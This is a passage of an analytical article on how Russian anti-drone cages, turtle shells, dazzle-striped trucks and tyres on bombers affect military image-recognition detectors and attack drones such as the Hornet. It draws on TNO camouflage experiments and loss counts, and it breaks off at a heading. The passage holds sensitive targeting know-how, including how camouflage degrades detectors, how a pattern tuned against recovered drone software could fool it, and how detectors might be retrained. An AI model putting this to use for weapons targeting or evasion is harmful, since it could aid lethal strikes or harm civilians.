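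Russian workshops kept developing their add-on armour. On 2 November, a Telegram channel published pictures of T-72B3 and T-80BVM tanks under frames wrapped in layers of steel cable, according to C-UAS Hub, a trade site on counter-drone equipment. The site gives no year, but Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s tanks can finally shoot through their drone armor. Ukraine noticed* (2026) dates these "hedgehog" tanks to 2025. It also dates turtle tanks to 2023, which the record from April 2024 contradicts. It reports that one porcupine tank survived more than 70 drone strikes in the summer of 2025 before Ukrainian drones destroyed it.

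In January 2026, Euromaidan Press reported blueprints, apparently from the Omsk tank plant, for a boxy cage whose front half the crew can unpin and fold back. Older shells had stopped the turret from turning, but this design lets it turn through half a circle. Within a few weeks, a Ukrainian tank appeared with a similar cage attached to its turret. In June 2026, DefenseMirror's *Russian T-72 Tanks Don “Turtle-back” Anti-drone Protection* described a T-72 with lattice screens around nearly the whole turret and up to 70% of the hull, though it gave no source for that figure.

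### What the armour hides from a camera

From a drone, a tank looks like a long rectangle with a rounded turret in the middle and a thin barrel pointing out of it. A detector trained on pictures of ordinary tanks probably relies on those shapes. The table shows how each modification affects them. The entries on heat are inferences from the shape of the armour, because no heat measurements are public.

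| Modification | Outline | Turret and barrel | Heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roof cage, from 2021 | Hull unchanged, grid or plate over the middle | Turret partly hidden, barrel visible | Engine still exposed |
| Turtle shell, from April 2024 | Box or trapezoid, sometimes longer than the hull | Turret hidden and often fixed, barrel hidden or poking out in front | Engine deck covered, rear often open |
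| Porcupine and hedgehog, from May 2024 and late 2025 | Ragged edge, suspension partly covered on hedgehogs | Turret hidden | Probably more broken up than under a plain shell |
| Hinged or turret-mounted cage, 2026 | Box around the turret, hull largely visible | Turret hidden, barrel free to move | Engine partly exposed |

A Ukrainian brigade's thermal drone footage from 2 May 2024 shows the profile of the shell, which suggests that the shell also alters the shape a thermal camera picks up, though the picture was too coarse to show how the shell was built. Crews also draped camouflage netting over several shells and cages, at least partly to make aiming harder, so the nets' effect on recognition was intended.

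Observers had trouble identifying the vehicles under the shells. Army Recognition (2024) called it "nearly impossible" to identify the second turtle tank and assumed it was a T-72 because that is the most common Russian tank. An analyst quoted by Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, took the first one for a T-90, though he was joking. When Ukrainian drones burned a vehicle with a similar shell, nicknamed Scorpion, in May, one open-source group thought it was an unusual MT-LB, a light tracked carrier. The Armourer's Bench judged it more likely a T-62M tank with its gun removed.

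Russian units had put similar shells on the T-62, the T-72, probably the T-80, infantry fighting vehicles and the MT-LB. If two types look identical from outside, a program can only guess between them. This matters a great deal to analysts who use detections to count how many T-72s a regiment has left, but hardly matters to some other users, since a vehicle with a shell leading an assault is a target whatever its type.

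Finding the vehicle is a separate problem, and it was easier for people, because a tank that looks like a moving shed is so odd that everyone noticed it. According to Trench Art, social media users found a video of the first turtle tank inside its hangar, which led a Ukrainian drone to its base. A typical detector doesn't flag objects for looking odd. It scores each part of the picture for every class it knows and draws a box only where a score passes a threshold. A turtle tank might score low for every class, including tank and truck, in which case the detector reports nothing.

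Some cues remained visible on turtle tanks. Most carried a mine plough or roller in front to clear a path for the vehicles behind, and their lower tracks usually showed. These are the kind of features that Hardt and colleagues recommend relying on, because a crew that removes the plough can no longer clear the path. But they would help a detector only if its training pictures contained enough ploughs, and hedgehog tanks also cover part of the suspension.

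Cages also don't reliably show which side a vehicle belongs to. Ukraine copied the roof cages, the cable armour and, within weeks, the turret cage. A detector that learned in 2022 to associate cages with Russian tanks would now make dangerous mistakes.

### Foliage, netting and multi-spectral covers at TNO

There appears to be no public test of a detector on caged or shelled tanks. The nearest substitute is the TNO camouflage experiment by Stein and colleagues, in which the detector scored 86.6 mAP on 190 pictures of vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on pictures of the same seven vehicle types with camouflage. The camouflaged set combined 93 pictures of vehicles under foliage, 141 under netting and 69 under multi-spectral covers, which are meant to hide a vehicle from infrared and other sensors as well as from the eye.

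They began with GroundingDINO, a detector that had already learned from large collections of general pictures, and continued its training on their 360 uncamouflaged pictures. Every result is an average of three training runs. To prepare the detector for camouflage, they tried several ways of altering those pictures:

- Black bars across the image, which cover between 20 and 40% of it and look like no real camouflage.
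- Flux and Qwen, two image-editing models that take a written instruction to add, say, netting to the vehicle while leaving the rest of the scene alone.
- Qwen after further training on a few real photographs of camouflaged vehicles.

A second program drew the boxes around the vehicles in the edited pictures, and people corrected its mistakes. The team trained the detector on mixtures in which 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the pictures were edited ones. The main results, in mAP, are for the 25% mixture unless the column heading gives another:

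| Test pictures | Types | No camouflage in training | Black bars | Qwen | Qwen with further training, half the pictures edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage (190) | 7 | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 | 85.6 |
| All camouflage (303) | 7 | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 | 64.9 |
| Foliage (93) | 7 | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 | 62.9 |
| Netting (141) | 7 | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| Multi-spectral (69) | 4 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 | 79.8 |

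Without preparation, the detector lost about 32 points to foliage, 26 to netting and 11 to multi-spectral covers. Stein and colleagues attribute this order to branches and nets breaking up the silhouette and edges that detectors use, while a multi-spectral cover changes the surface and leaves the contours mostly intact. If they are right, a turtle shell should lower the score more than any of the three, because it replaces the whole silhouette. But the 11-point loss is not a clean comparison, since the pictures of multi-spectral covers show only four of the seven types and the score of 86.6 is for all seven.

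The paper's headline gains of 20.1 points on foliage, 14.4 on netting and 4.4 on multi-spectral covers did not all come from one detector. The foliage and netting gains came from a detector trained on ordinary Qwen edits, which scored 4.5 points below the unprepared detector on multi-spectral covers. The multi-spectral gain needed edits from the version of Qwen with further training, and a training set in which half the pictures were edited. The resulting detector scored 11 points lower on foliage than the first. A unit that does not know which cover the enemy will use next has to choose between the two detectors or run both.

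The gain of 4.4 points is also uncertain, because it is the best of 32 combinations of method and proportion tried on the same 69 pictures, and the best of many noisy results tends to overstate how well a method works. Putting simple black bars in half of the training pictures gave a score of 77.3 on that test. The gains on foliage and netting are too large to dismiss for this reason, although they are probably a little high too. The team had no separate camouflaged pictures for choosing between designs, and it focused on the 25% proportion because that did best on the test pictures.

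The main limitation for a military reader is that the pictures are close-ups from the ground. The scores therefore mainly measure how well the detector identifies a vehicle's type, and are little evidence of whether it would find one from a drone. Six of the seven types have a turret, a barrel and tracks, and much of the loss comes from the detector mistaking one of these for another.

Only one of the seven vehicles in the camouflage test, the T-90, is Russian. *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain* (Fokkinga, van Woerden et al., 2026) also lists the 15 types in what seems to be the same TNO collection, and 11 of them are Western. Neither group includes the T-62 or the T-72, on which Russian crews built most of the identifiable turtle tanks.

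### Training on a change before it appears

The TNO detector that did well on foliage and netting had never trained on a real picture of a camouflaged vehicle. This suggests that developers could prepare for enemy adaptation by adding the expected changes to old pictures and training on them.

The detector's training images contained no camouflage, but Qwen's almost certainly included many branches and nets, which is how Stein and colleagues explain its success with them. Multi-spectral covers are rare outside military photography, and Qwen's edits involving them lowered the score. To fix this, the team had Qwen remove the covers from 14 real photographs of vehicles, then trained it on the resulting before-and-after pairs. The fix therefore depended on having real photographs of the covers.

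In early April 2024 nobody had photographed a turtle tank. An image editor could probably have drawn a tank inside a shed, but only if someone had thought to ask for one. TWZ's editor, Tyler Rogoway, wrote in its report on the first turtle tank that it was hard to imagine a more elaborate defence against cheap drones, though he expected something stranger to come along, and the porcupine tank appeared 27 days later.

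Developers can avoid guessing what the enemy will do by training detectors on images that are as varied as possible, with random textures, lighting, backgrounds and obstructions, in the hope that the range will cover it. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) reviews this work for TNO and FOI, the Swedish defence research agency. It reports that greater variety often helps more than greater realism when a detector trained on synthetic images has to work on real ones. It also concludes that there is "no assurance" that varied training will produce a robust detector, because it is hard to anticipate what will vary and some of it may be impossible to predict.

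The black bars in the TNO experiment are a small test of this idea. They raised the overall score on camouflaged vehicles by 5.8 points, compared with 13.1 for Qwen's realistic edits. Presumably the bars taught the detector to identify a vehicle from the parts still visible, which should help with any kind of cover. The other 7 points came from edits that resembled the test camouflage, so a developer who guesses the enemy's camouflage wrong would not get them. The 5.8-point gain may not carry over to a turtle shell either, because it leaves so little of the vehicle visible.

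Real pictures are far more useful for training than synthetic ones, even in tiny numbers. Fokkinga and colleagues trained a detector on the 15 vehicle types using different mixtures of the two and tested it on 449 real photographs. Their scores use a more lenient version of mAP, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half, so they are not comparable with the camouflage results.

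| Training pictures | mAP at 50% overlap |
|---|---|
| 2,250 computer-rendered pictures only | 26.6 |
| 8 real pictures per type | 62.9 |
| 8 real per type, plus the rendered pictures | 77.8 |
| 24 real per type | 83.1 |
| 24 real per type, plus the rendered pictures | 87.9 |

Rendered pictures work poorly as the only training data but are valuable as a supplement. Adding them to eight real photographs recovers about three quarters of the benefit of having 24 real ones. Similarly, in the camouflage experiment, the detector did worse when it was trained only on edited pictures. It scored 54.9 on camouflaged vehicles with Qwen's edits and 30.0 with Flux's, compared with 56.8 with no preparation. Stein and colleagues think the detector had learned the editor's flaws. Hofmeijer and colleagues suspect that a few real pictures correct this kind of error, but they call the question open.

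Eight photographs of turtle tanks were available quickly. By the start of May 2024, less than four weeks after the first appeared, The Armourer's Bench had logged more than eight vehicles with shells. But the shells differed from one another, unlike Leopard tanks, which share a design. Some were corrugated and some flat, some painted and some rusty, and many of the pictures were blurred frames from a drone's video feed. The result for ordinary vehicles therefore probably overstates how well eight pictures of home-made armour would work.

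Synthetic pictures can also be useful even if the evaluator cannot guess the exact modification. Hofmeijer and colleagues describe using them as a probe, by changing one thing in a scene, holding everything else fixed and measuring the effect. An evaluator testing a tank detector could cover the turret, then the barrel, then the tracks, and record how far recall drops each time. If recall collapses when the turret is covered, a photograph of any new armour that covers turrets is a reason to distrust the old test score, even before anyone has collected enough pictures to measure the drop. Hofmeijer and colleagues warn that the results are only as good as the simulation. Few people have used synthetic data this way so far.

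The 2026 Omsk cage is better suited to training on synthetic images than any earlier modification. Its drawings circulated on social media, so a developer could build a 3D model, render the cage in its raised and folded positions, and train on those images before many such tanks reached the front. If the factory builds thousands of cages to one pattern, the images will match most of them. But Euromaidan Press reports that front-line workshops still make most Russian anti-drone armour, using whatever steel they have.

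## Striped trucks against AI-guided drones, 2026

Cages and shells confuse image recognition mostly by accident. In late May 2026, photographs appeared of Russian supply trucks with black and white stripes. Stripes don't stop explosives, and they make a truck easier for people to see. Russian military bloggers said the stripes were meant to confuse drones that use AI to identify targets. If they were right, Russia was deliberately adapting to image classifiers, as it probably did in 2023 when it laid old tyres on the wings of its bombers.

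The public evidence on whether the stripes work consists of photographs and opinion. No one appears to have published a test of a detector against striped trucks, or a count of how many the drones missed.

### Hornets on the supply roads

The bloggers meant the Hornet, a polystyrene attack drone made by Perennial Autonomy, the American company of former Google chief Eric Schmidt. It has a range of 150 to 190 km, cruises at 100 to 120 km/h and carries a warhead of up to 5 kg, according to *РФ навчилася протидіяти дронам Hornet, що влаштували "логістичний локдаун"*, a report by the Ukrainian news agency УНІАН. Each drone costs $5,000 to $6,000, and a Starlink satellite terminal connects it to its operator.

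The American-funded broadcaster RFE/RL reported that Ukrainian units began flying Hornet drones in spring 2026 as part of a campaign against Russian supply traffic up to 200 km behind the front. In May the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, announced the Logistic Lockdown programme to expand these strikes. Vesti.bg's *Тактика от 100 години*, which draws on The Telegraph, says that medium-range strikes quadrupled between February and May, and that the open-source group Tochnyi located 130 strikes on supply vehicles in May alone. It also says that the Hornet's target recognition was trained on thousands of hours of video of Russian equipment. No test score for the Hornet seems to be public, so there is no baseline for measuring a decline.

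The first dated report of a striped truck is from 30 May. According to Khomenko's *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, the Ukrainian site Defense Express described a photograph of a painted KamAZ, a common Russian heavy truck, that day. A day later, www1.ru's *"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026) presented the paint to Russian readers as a measure against the Hornet, and added that nobody had yet reported how well it worked in the field. Within days a second pattern appeared, a swirling, leaf-like design on a Ural truck. On both trucks the paint covered nearly everything, including the wheels and tyres, according to TWZ.

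RFE/RL suggested that the second pattern might show Russia already varying its paint to stay ahead of retraining. That seems unlikely because the two patterns were seen only a few days apart. In that time, Ukraine would have had to collect pictures, retrain its model and field the new version, and Russia would have had to notice. The photographs would look the same if two workshops had each painted a different make of truck in their own way.

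Press reports call the scheme "dazzle" after the paint that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for ships in 1917. To aim a torpedo, a submarine officer had to judge a ship's speed and heading from cues such as the height of its masts, and bold shapes spoiled his estimate. Defense Express pointed out that recognition software does not aim this way, so the success or failure of dazzle at sea is weak evidence about trucks. The stripes might, however, make a truck look unlike the trucks the software was trained on.

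### Search, selection and the final dive

The most detailed description of a Hornet attack comes from Dmitry Kuzyakin, a Russian engineer who wanted to play down the drone's intelligence. In Lenta.ru's *Миф об «умном ИИ» в дроне ВСУ Hornet развеяли* (2026), he says the drone has its starting point, its direction and the distance to fly. It reaches a road, turns along it on a route stored in advance, and switches on its recognition system, which looks for the types of object in its database. Paint on a truck cannot affect the flight to the road, but it could affect the search if the software scores a striped truck too low to report it.

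An operator then selects a target, often one that the software has flagged. Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology agency, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises the strike, although some experts suspect that the Hornet can find and hit targets on its own. A striped truck is obvious to an operator watching the video, and Defense Express wrote that once a striped KamAZ is in his sights, the paint will have little effect except perhaps a psychological one.

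After that the drone flies itself into the target. One Russian blogger claimed the stripes would disrupt this stage. TWZ thought they were more likely meant to disrupt the search, and the engineering supports that view. Software that has locked on to an object typically follows it from one video frame to the next, so the object needs to stand out from the road and fields around it. High-contrast stripes probably make this tracking easier. How the Hornet's software tracks targets is not public.

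The effect of the stripes also depends on the type of camera. A thermal camera records the heat that a truck gives off, and the engine and tyres are as warm under stripes as under green paint. Branka Marijan, a Canadian researcher on military technology, made this argument in a France 24 article, which Modern Ghana reprinted as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026). Black paint absorbs more sunlight than white, however, so the stripes might show faintly in a thermal picture on a sunny day. Nick Reynolds of RUSI listed as open questions whether the paint itself reduces a truck's heat signature and whether Russia combines it with thermal camouflage. УНІАН describes the Hornet's recognition as optical, which suggests an ordinary camera, but other Ukrainian drones combine ordinary and thermal cameras.

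So the value of the paint depends heavily on how closely a person is watching. Suppose that the software finds 90% of plain trucks and 40% of striped ones, and that the operator, looking at the same video, finds some share of trucks without its help. If the two miss trucks independently, the chance that at least one of them finds a given truck is

1 − (1 − a)(1 − q)

where a is the software's recall and q is the operator's. With invented values for q:

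| Operator | Finds unaided (q) | Plain truck found | Striped truck found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watches one drone's video throughout | 0.8 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Glances at many drones' videos in turn | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.46 |

In the first row the paint helps a little, but that benefit may disappear because stripes catch the eye. If they raise q from 0.8 to 0.95, an operator and his software together find 97% of striped trucks, practically the same share as for plain ones. In the second row the paint halves the chance of being found.

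In mid-2026 the first row was closer to normal. Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist, reports that most combat drones still had a human pilot. But the Hornet's attack sequence could allow one person to supervise several drones, and other manufacturers are moving the same way. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose Ukrainian company The Fourth Law builds a drone that steers itself over the last 500 metres, told NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) that such software can also navigate or choose a target without a human. As software takes over more of the operator's steps, the second row becomes more realistic and stripes become more useful.

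### Would the software miss a striped truck?

Geert De Cubber, who works on autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that dazzle patterns would certainly affect a detector's performance if they were missing from its training pictures. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said the paint pushes trucks "out of distribution" for the classifier.

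Both statements are sound, but neither expert had tested the Hornet's software or estimated the size of the loss. The effect could be small, because stripes leave the truck's outline, cab, wheels and shadow unchanged, whereas the branches and nets in the TNO experiment broke up the outline. A Hornet's camera also records the same truck many times from changing angles as the drone flies along the road, and a few good frames may be enough. But all those frames show the same stripes, so if the paint causes the low score, more frames will not help much.

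The Economist compared the stripes to adversarial examples, images or objects that researchers design to exploit the quirks of a vision program. In a 2017 example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the pattern on a plastic turtle's shell led a program to classify it as a rifle. The turtle is a limited precedent because the researchers computed its pattern by testing candidates against the program they wanted to fool. Nothing in the photographs suggests that Russian painters did the same with the Hornet's detector, and if they did not, they were relying only on the stripes being new to it. However, Russia does shoot down Hornets, so it may have recovered some or all of the software. A pattern optimised against that software could be much more effective, and would probably look less like zebra stripes.

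One Russian blogger who published the photographs doubted that breaking up the silhouette would affect modern algorithms, and said that only combat would show whether it did.

### Retraining, and repainting

Humphreys expects any particular paint pattern to work only briefly. He told RFE/RL that Ukraine would need to retrain its classifier on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, but that Russia could then change the pattern and Ukraine would have to retrain again. According to The Economist's article, the retraining happens almost by itself, since striped trucks will appear in the training data once they are common.

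Developers probably don't need thousands of photographs of real striped trucks to retrain a detector. Paint is far easier to imitate than a steel shell because it doesn't change the truck's shape. A developer can recolour existing pictures on a computer, or buy a truck and paint it. In the TNO experiment, edited pictures recovered almost half of the lost performance without any real photographs of camouflage. Adding random patterns to the training pictures could also teach the detector to ignore paint, which would make a new Russian pattern much less effective.

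De Cubber also said that military targeting software has to stay narrow, because a detector trained on military buses should not generalise to school buses. Hornets look for targets on roads that civilian and military vehicles share, and KamAZ and Ural trucks also have civilian owners. Colour may be one of the few things that distinguish an army truck from a grain truck, along with markings such as the letter Z that Russian forces paint on their vehicles. A detector that ignores paint would recognise more striped army trucks as trucks, but would have less basis for telling army trucks from civilian ones.

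Russia has the cost advantage in this exchange. Marijan called the paint a quick and cheap tool, which fits a war of attrition in which each side tries to make the other spend effort on adapting. The number of pictures Ukraine needs does not show how quickly it actually retrains its models. Brave1 would not discuss specifics with RFE/RL, but its spokesman said that the Russians were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting too. He told The Economist that Ukraine was adapting faster, but gave no figures.

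### A disguise that identifies its wearer

TWZ raised the opposite possibility, that developers could teach a drone to hunt for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, so the drone could treat any striped truck as hostile by default. This would solve De Cubber's problem, because the paint would supply the information that a plain KamAZ lacks.

Marijan warned that a system trained too aggressively on one pattern may flag things that merely resemble it, such as a logo on a civilian vehicle or printing on a building. How serious this is depends on how many trucks carry the stripes. On a road with 800 civilian and 200 military trucks, a detector that finds 90% of the striped trucks but wrongly flags one civilian truck in 200 would raise four false alarms, however many of the military trucks have stripes.

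| Striped trucks among the 200 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 4 | 31% |
| 20 | 18 | 4 | 82% |
| 200 | 180 | 4 | 98% |

When few trucks have stripes, most alarms are false, and each false alarm may put a civilian driver at risk. Stripes are a reliable sign only when much of the fleet has them, and by then Russia has a strong reason to cover them with a coat of green paint. It could also paint stripes on civilian trucks. A detector that depended on stripes would then miss plain trucks or attack the wrong ones. It is therefore safer to use stripes as one clue among several, in a model that still recognises ordinary trucks well.

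### Tyres on bombers

Satellite images from August 2023 show old car tyres in rows on the wings and fuselage of Tu-95 bombers at Russia's Engels air base. TWZ was the first to suggest that the tyres were meant to confuse cruise missiles and drones that compare the camera's view with a stored picture of the target. These weapons steer towards whatever part of the scene best matches the picture, and the tyres make the wing a poor match.

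In September 2024 Schuyler Moore, the first chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used the tyres as an unclassified example in a discussion of AI models and data sets. She said that if you look for a plane from above and somebody puts tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". TWZ takes this as confirmation of its theory. Her remark is good evidence that American officials knew that tyres could fool some vision models, but she gave no scores and did not say that a missile had ever missed a bomber because of them. According to TWZ, Moore also said that programmers can spend inordinate amounts of time on computer vision for very little gain.

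Her remark came 13 months after the first images, which was enough time for developers to add tyre-covered aircraft to their training pictures. She may have been describing older tests, or few developers may have bothered, since a parked bomber is easier to disguise than to recognise, and an attacker who knows where it is can aim at its coordinates instead. An attacker can't do that with a truck driving on a highway, so it matters more whether the software recognises the truck.

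### Signs of spread, and what Ukraine reported later

By July, some Russian drones also had dazzle paint, according to The Economist, presumably to make them harder for Ukrainian interceptor drones to identify. Aktuálně.cz's *Proč ruské Kamazy vypadají jako zebry* says that stripes are increasingly replacing ordinary camouflage on Russian trucks. SOFX's *Russia Revives WWI-Era ‘Dazzle’ Camouflage on KamAZ Trucks* (2026) said much the same on 3 June, four days after the first report. Neither gives a count, and a few striking, widely shared photographs can easily look like a trend.

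Ukrainian units dismissed the paint. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, whose 422nd Unmanned Systems Regiment flies Hornets over the main highway to Crimea, said his men would burn the trucks whether Russia painted them as zebras, ostriches or rhinos, according to Gazzetta.gr's *Το καμουφλάζ «ζέβρα» της Ρωσίας*. A commander would be unlikely to admit that the paint was working, but he was still reporting successes months later. The Kyiv Independent's *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea’s highways* (2026), with reporting from the end of August, describes Hornets hitting Russian trucks daily. The Russian countermeasures it describes are mobile fire groups guarding the columns, interceptor drones and changes of route. Kolesnyk said these brought down some of his drones but had not made a critical difference.

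After the summer, УНІАН quoted a less optimistic account by a Ukrainian senior lieutenant with the call sign Alex. He wrote that the Russians had found ways to counter the Hornet to some extent, without saying which, and he also mentioned problems with Starlink. A drop in successful strikes in the autumn would therefore not prove that the paint worked. In October Kuzyakin argued that the drone's recognition is crude. The stripes would have supported his argument if they had worked, but Lenta.ru's report of his remarks does not mention them.

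Someone with access to the strike videos could better measure the paint's effect by counting the striped trucks among those hit. If one truck in ten on the roads were striped and the paint did nothing, about 13 of the 130 strikes in a month like May should fall on striped trucks. If the paint halved a truck's risk, the figure would be about 7. Chance alone moves the 13 up or down by three or four, so one month of strikes would only just reveal a halving, and detecting a smaller effect would take several months. The share of trucks that are striped is harder to find, because it requires a count of all the trucks on the road, including those the drones flew past without the software reporting them, and the published videos show only the hits.

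## From tanks to motorcycles and small groups on foot

Steel shells and striped paint changed how Russian vehicles look. Over the same years, the Russian army also changed what it sent forward, and in 2025 it mostly attacked on foot. This shifted the mix of classes in a detector's images, which can make its test score wrong even if the vehicles look the same.

### What the loss counts show

Oryx and Warspotting are groups of open-source analysts who count lost equipment from photographs and videos. By 22 November 2022, Oryx had counted 7,629 Russian losses, according to Shephard Media's *Why Russia has lost over three times as many ground vehicles*. They included 1,503 tanks, 1,754 infantry fighting vehicles and 1,988 trucks and utility vehicles. Adding personnel carriers and other armoured fighting vehicles brings the armour to 4,245, about two for every truck or utility vehicle. A test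 set built from that year's footage would have consisted mostly of armour.

Warspotting found 26 lost Russian vehicles a day in 2022, 10 in 2023 and 16 in 2024, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia parked the tanks in 2025—and gained 30% more ground* (2026). Around the start of May 2025 the number halved to fewer than eight a day and stayed there for the rest of the year.

The Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American think tank that publishes daily assessments of the fighting, thinks Russia was probably both short of vehicles and choosing not to send them, Euromaidan Press reported. According to the article with Warspotting's figures, the second cause is more likely, because Russia still had many thousands of armoured vehicles but infantry could slip past drones that easily spot a vehicle. Russia took 4,336 km² in 2025, up from 3,363 km² in 2024. An analyst quoted in another Euromaidan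 Press article found that the number of Russian armoured personnel carriers had grown by 38%, and said mechanised assaults "remain a consistent tactic". The cause affects when a detector will next meet tanks. They would return as workshops refilled the units if Russia was short of armour, or whenever the drones could not see if it was hiding from them.

Trench Art's *Scooters, Bikes, Cars and Golf Carts Now Account for 90% of Russian Losses*, from about May 2025, reports a sharper change, with unarmoured vehicles rising from 25% to 90% of Russian losses within a year. It does not say whose count it used, but the count is very unlikely to be Warspotting's. Warspotting's rate of 16 vehicles a day comes to about 480 a month, and 10% of that would be 48 armoured vehicles, whereas Trench Art writes that Russia was still losing hundreds. The 90% seems closer to the claims of Ukraine's General Staff.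 Odessa Journal (2026) puts the Ukrainian figure for April 2025 at 4,104 vehicles destroyed, apparently not counting tanks. That total probably includes many supply trucks far from any assault.

The General Staff's numbers also run high. It claimed 322 tanks and 430 armoured combat vehicles for the winter of 2025–26, according to 112.ua's *Russian Military Suffers Nearly 93,000 Casualties and Heavy Equipment Losses* (2026). That is about 250 armoured vehicles a month, more than the number of vehicles of all kinds that Warspotting confirmed in a typical month of late 2025. Photographs miss some losses, so the true number may be between the two. The U.S. Army's *Historical Armor Losses* notes that the General Staff reports far more armour losses than defence ministries and think tanks usually do, and suggests that it has political motives, among others. Both types of count show that Russia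 lost less armour than in 2024, but neither gives a reliable breakdown of the classes used in assaults. Vehicle counts also leave out soldiers on foot, the class that grew most.

### From columns to pairs of soldiers

Light vehicles appeared in assaults well before the fall in losses. In May 2024 The Moscow Times (2024) wrote that the Ukrainian army was recording more Russian attacks using motorcycles, buggies, golf carts and unarmoured Ural trucks with anti-drone cages. According to *Russian Force Generation and Technological Adaptations Update May 7, 2025* (Evans, Trach and colleagues, 2025), ISW saw unarmoured civilian vehicles in assaults throughout the theatre from late autumn 2024. Odessa Journal, citing ISW, reported that Russian troops advanced near Bahatyr in spring 2025 using only motorcycles and civilian vehicles. Other attacks combined light and armoured vehicles. A Ukrainian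 spokesman quoted by Kyiv Post described a company-sized assault near Chasiv Yar with 13 armoured vehicles, several civilian vehicles and an unspecified number of motorcycles.

By June 2025, a standard Russian motorcycle squad had six to eight motorcycles with one or two riders each, two to four portable jammers and a drone detector. This description comes from *21st-Century Dragoons* (2025), a report by the Ukrainian open-source group Frontelligence, whose findings appear in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, June 24, 2025* (Evans, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). The report draws mainly on intercepted Russian documents and testimony from the front. Russian defence ministry documents also mentioned a plan to put more than half of the infantry on motorcycles, all-terrain vehicles and buggies. These documents are good evidence of how Russia meant to fight but weak evidence of how often it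 fought that way. No public count seems to give the share of assaults made on motorcycles.

*Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine* (Watling, 2025), based on visits to Ukrainian brigades and footage Watling reviewed up to August 2025, describes Russian soldiers infiltrating on foot in groups of two to five. They carry thermal sheeting or tents that they hold away from their bodies by handles, presumably so that body heat does not warm the fabric. A command post watches them by drone and directs them by radio. Once enough of them have settled near Ukrainian positions and the weather is bad, Russia sends buggies, motorcycles and sometimes armoured vehicles along the seams between Ukrainian units.

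The 2026 accounts come from Ukrainian officers, who have reason to portray the Russians as short of equipment, but the accounts fit what Watling saw. Brigadier General Yevhen Lasiychuk said that infantry fighting vehicles used to carry 20 to 30 soldiers towards his positions and that the Russians now come in groups of two or three (Censor.NET, *Russian army, due to heavy losses, has switched to offensive*). A brigade spokesman in the Kramatorsk sector said that the Russians attempted one assault in spring 2026 with ten motorcycles and three to five armoured vehicles, but that most infantry walked 15 to 20 km to the front (Censor.NET, *Russia is storming Kramatorsk sector with motorcycles and armoured vehicles*). Another brigade reported groups of two to four (Vivdych, 30 November 2026, *Russia steps up fixed-wing drone use near Lyman as ground freezes*).

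Armour never quite disappeared, though. Evans, Harvey and colleagues cite a Ukrainian sergeant near Siversk who said that Russian units made several mechanised assaults, then switched to small groups on foot once they had lost too much equipment. RBC-Ukraine (2025) reports that ISW saw a slight return of armour, in platoon-sized attacks, from early July 2025. In The Kyiv Independent's *No tanks, lone soldiers*, Viktor Trehubov, a Ukrainian military spokesman, said that tanks were generally absent except when Russia could provide mass drone support or when rain or fog kept Ukrainian drones from flying.

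On 13 November 2026, fog covered part of Donetsk region for nine hours and halved the number of Ukrainian drone flights, according to *As Fog Settled On The East, Russia Attacked Three Ways* (Axe, 2026). Russian forces used the fog to send armoured vehicles forward, and also tried to infiltrate on foot. The Ukrainians still spotted one column, which included several infantry fighting vehicles, about 14 km short of the contested zone. The attack suggests that Russia had been holding armour back at least partly because of drones, and had not simply run out. A detector trained only on the small groups seen that summer would have been out of date when the armour returned.

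### The same detector, a lower score

Suppose evaluators test a detector on footage in which 70% of the targets are tanks and 30% are motorcycles. It finds 90% of the tanks and 50% of the motorcycles. The headline recall is the average of the two, weighted by their shares:

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78

The enemy then changes to one tank for every four motorcycles. The detector is the same, and every tank and motorcycle looks as it did before:

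0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58

The detector now misses 42% of the targets instead of 22%.

In general the headline recall is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K

where w_k is the share of class k among the targets and r_k is the detector's recall on that class. A report that gives only R has fixed the weights at their values in the test set. If evaluators publish each r_k, a unit can insert the current shares and recalculate R. This does not make the detector any better at finding motorcycles, but the unit learns that it needs to improve.

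The calculation works only if the test set contained enough of the class that has become common. With 400 targets in the 70/30 mix, 120 are motorcycles, and the standard error of the recalculated 0.58 is about 0.037, twice that of the original 0.78. With only four motorcycles, the standard error of their recall would be about 0.25, and the recalculated score would be little better than a guess. Once evaluators report recall by class, they no longer need to match the enemy's mix in the test set and can collect extra pictures of rare classes in case those become common.

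The current shares are hard to find because a detector's log overstates the share of the classes it detects easily. Out of 100 targets, 20 tanks and 80 motorcycles, the detector above detects 18 tanks and 40 motorcycles. Tanks then make up 31% of the log, and weighting by the log's shares gives a headline recall of 0.62 instead of the true 0.58. Dividing each count by the recall for that class recovers the true numbers, since 18/0.9 is 20 and 40/0.5 is 80. Counts of destroyed vehicles have a similar bias, but nobody has published a recall for the whole process of finding, hitting and filming them.

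### When recall per class is out of date too

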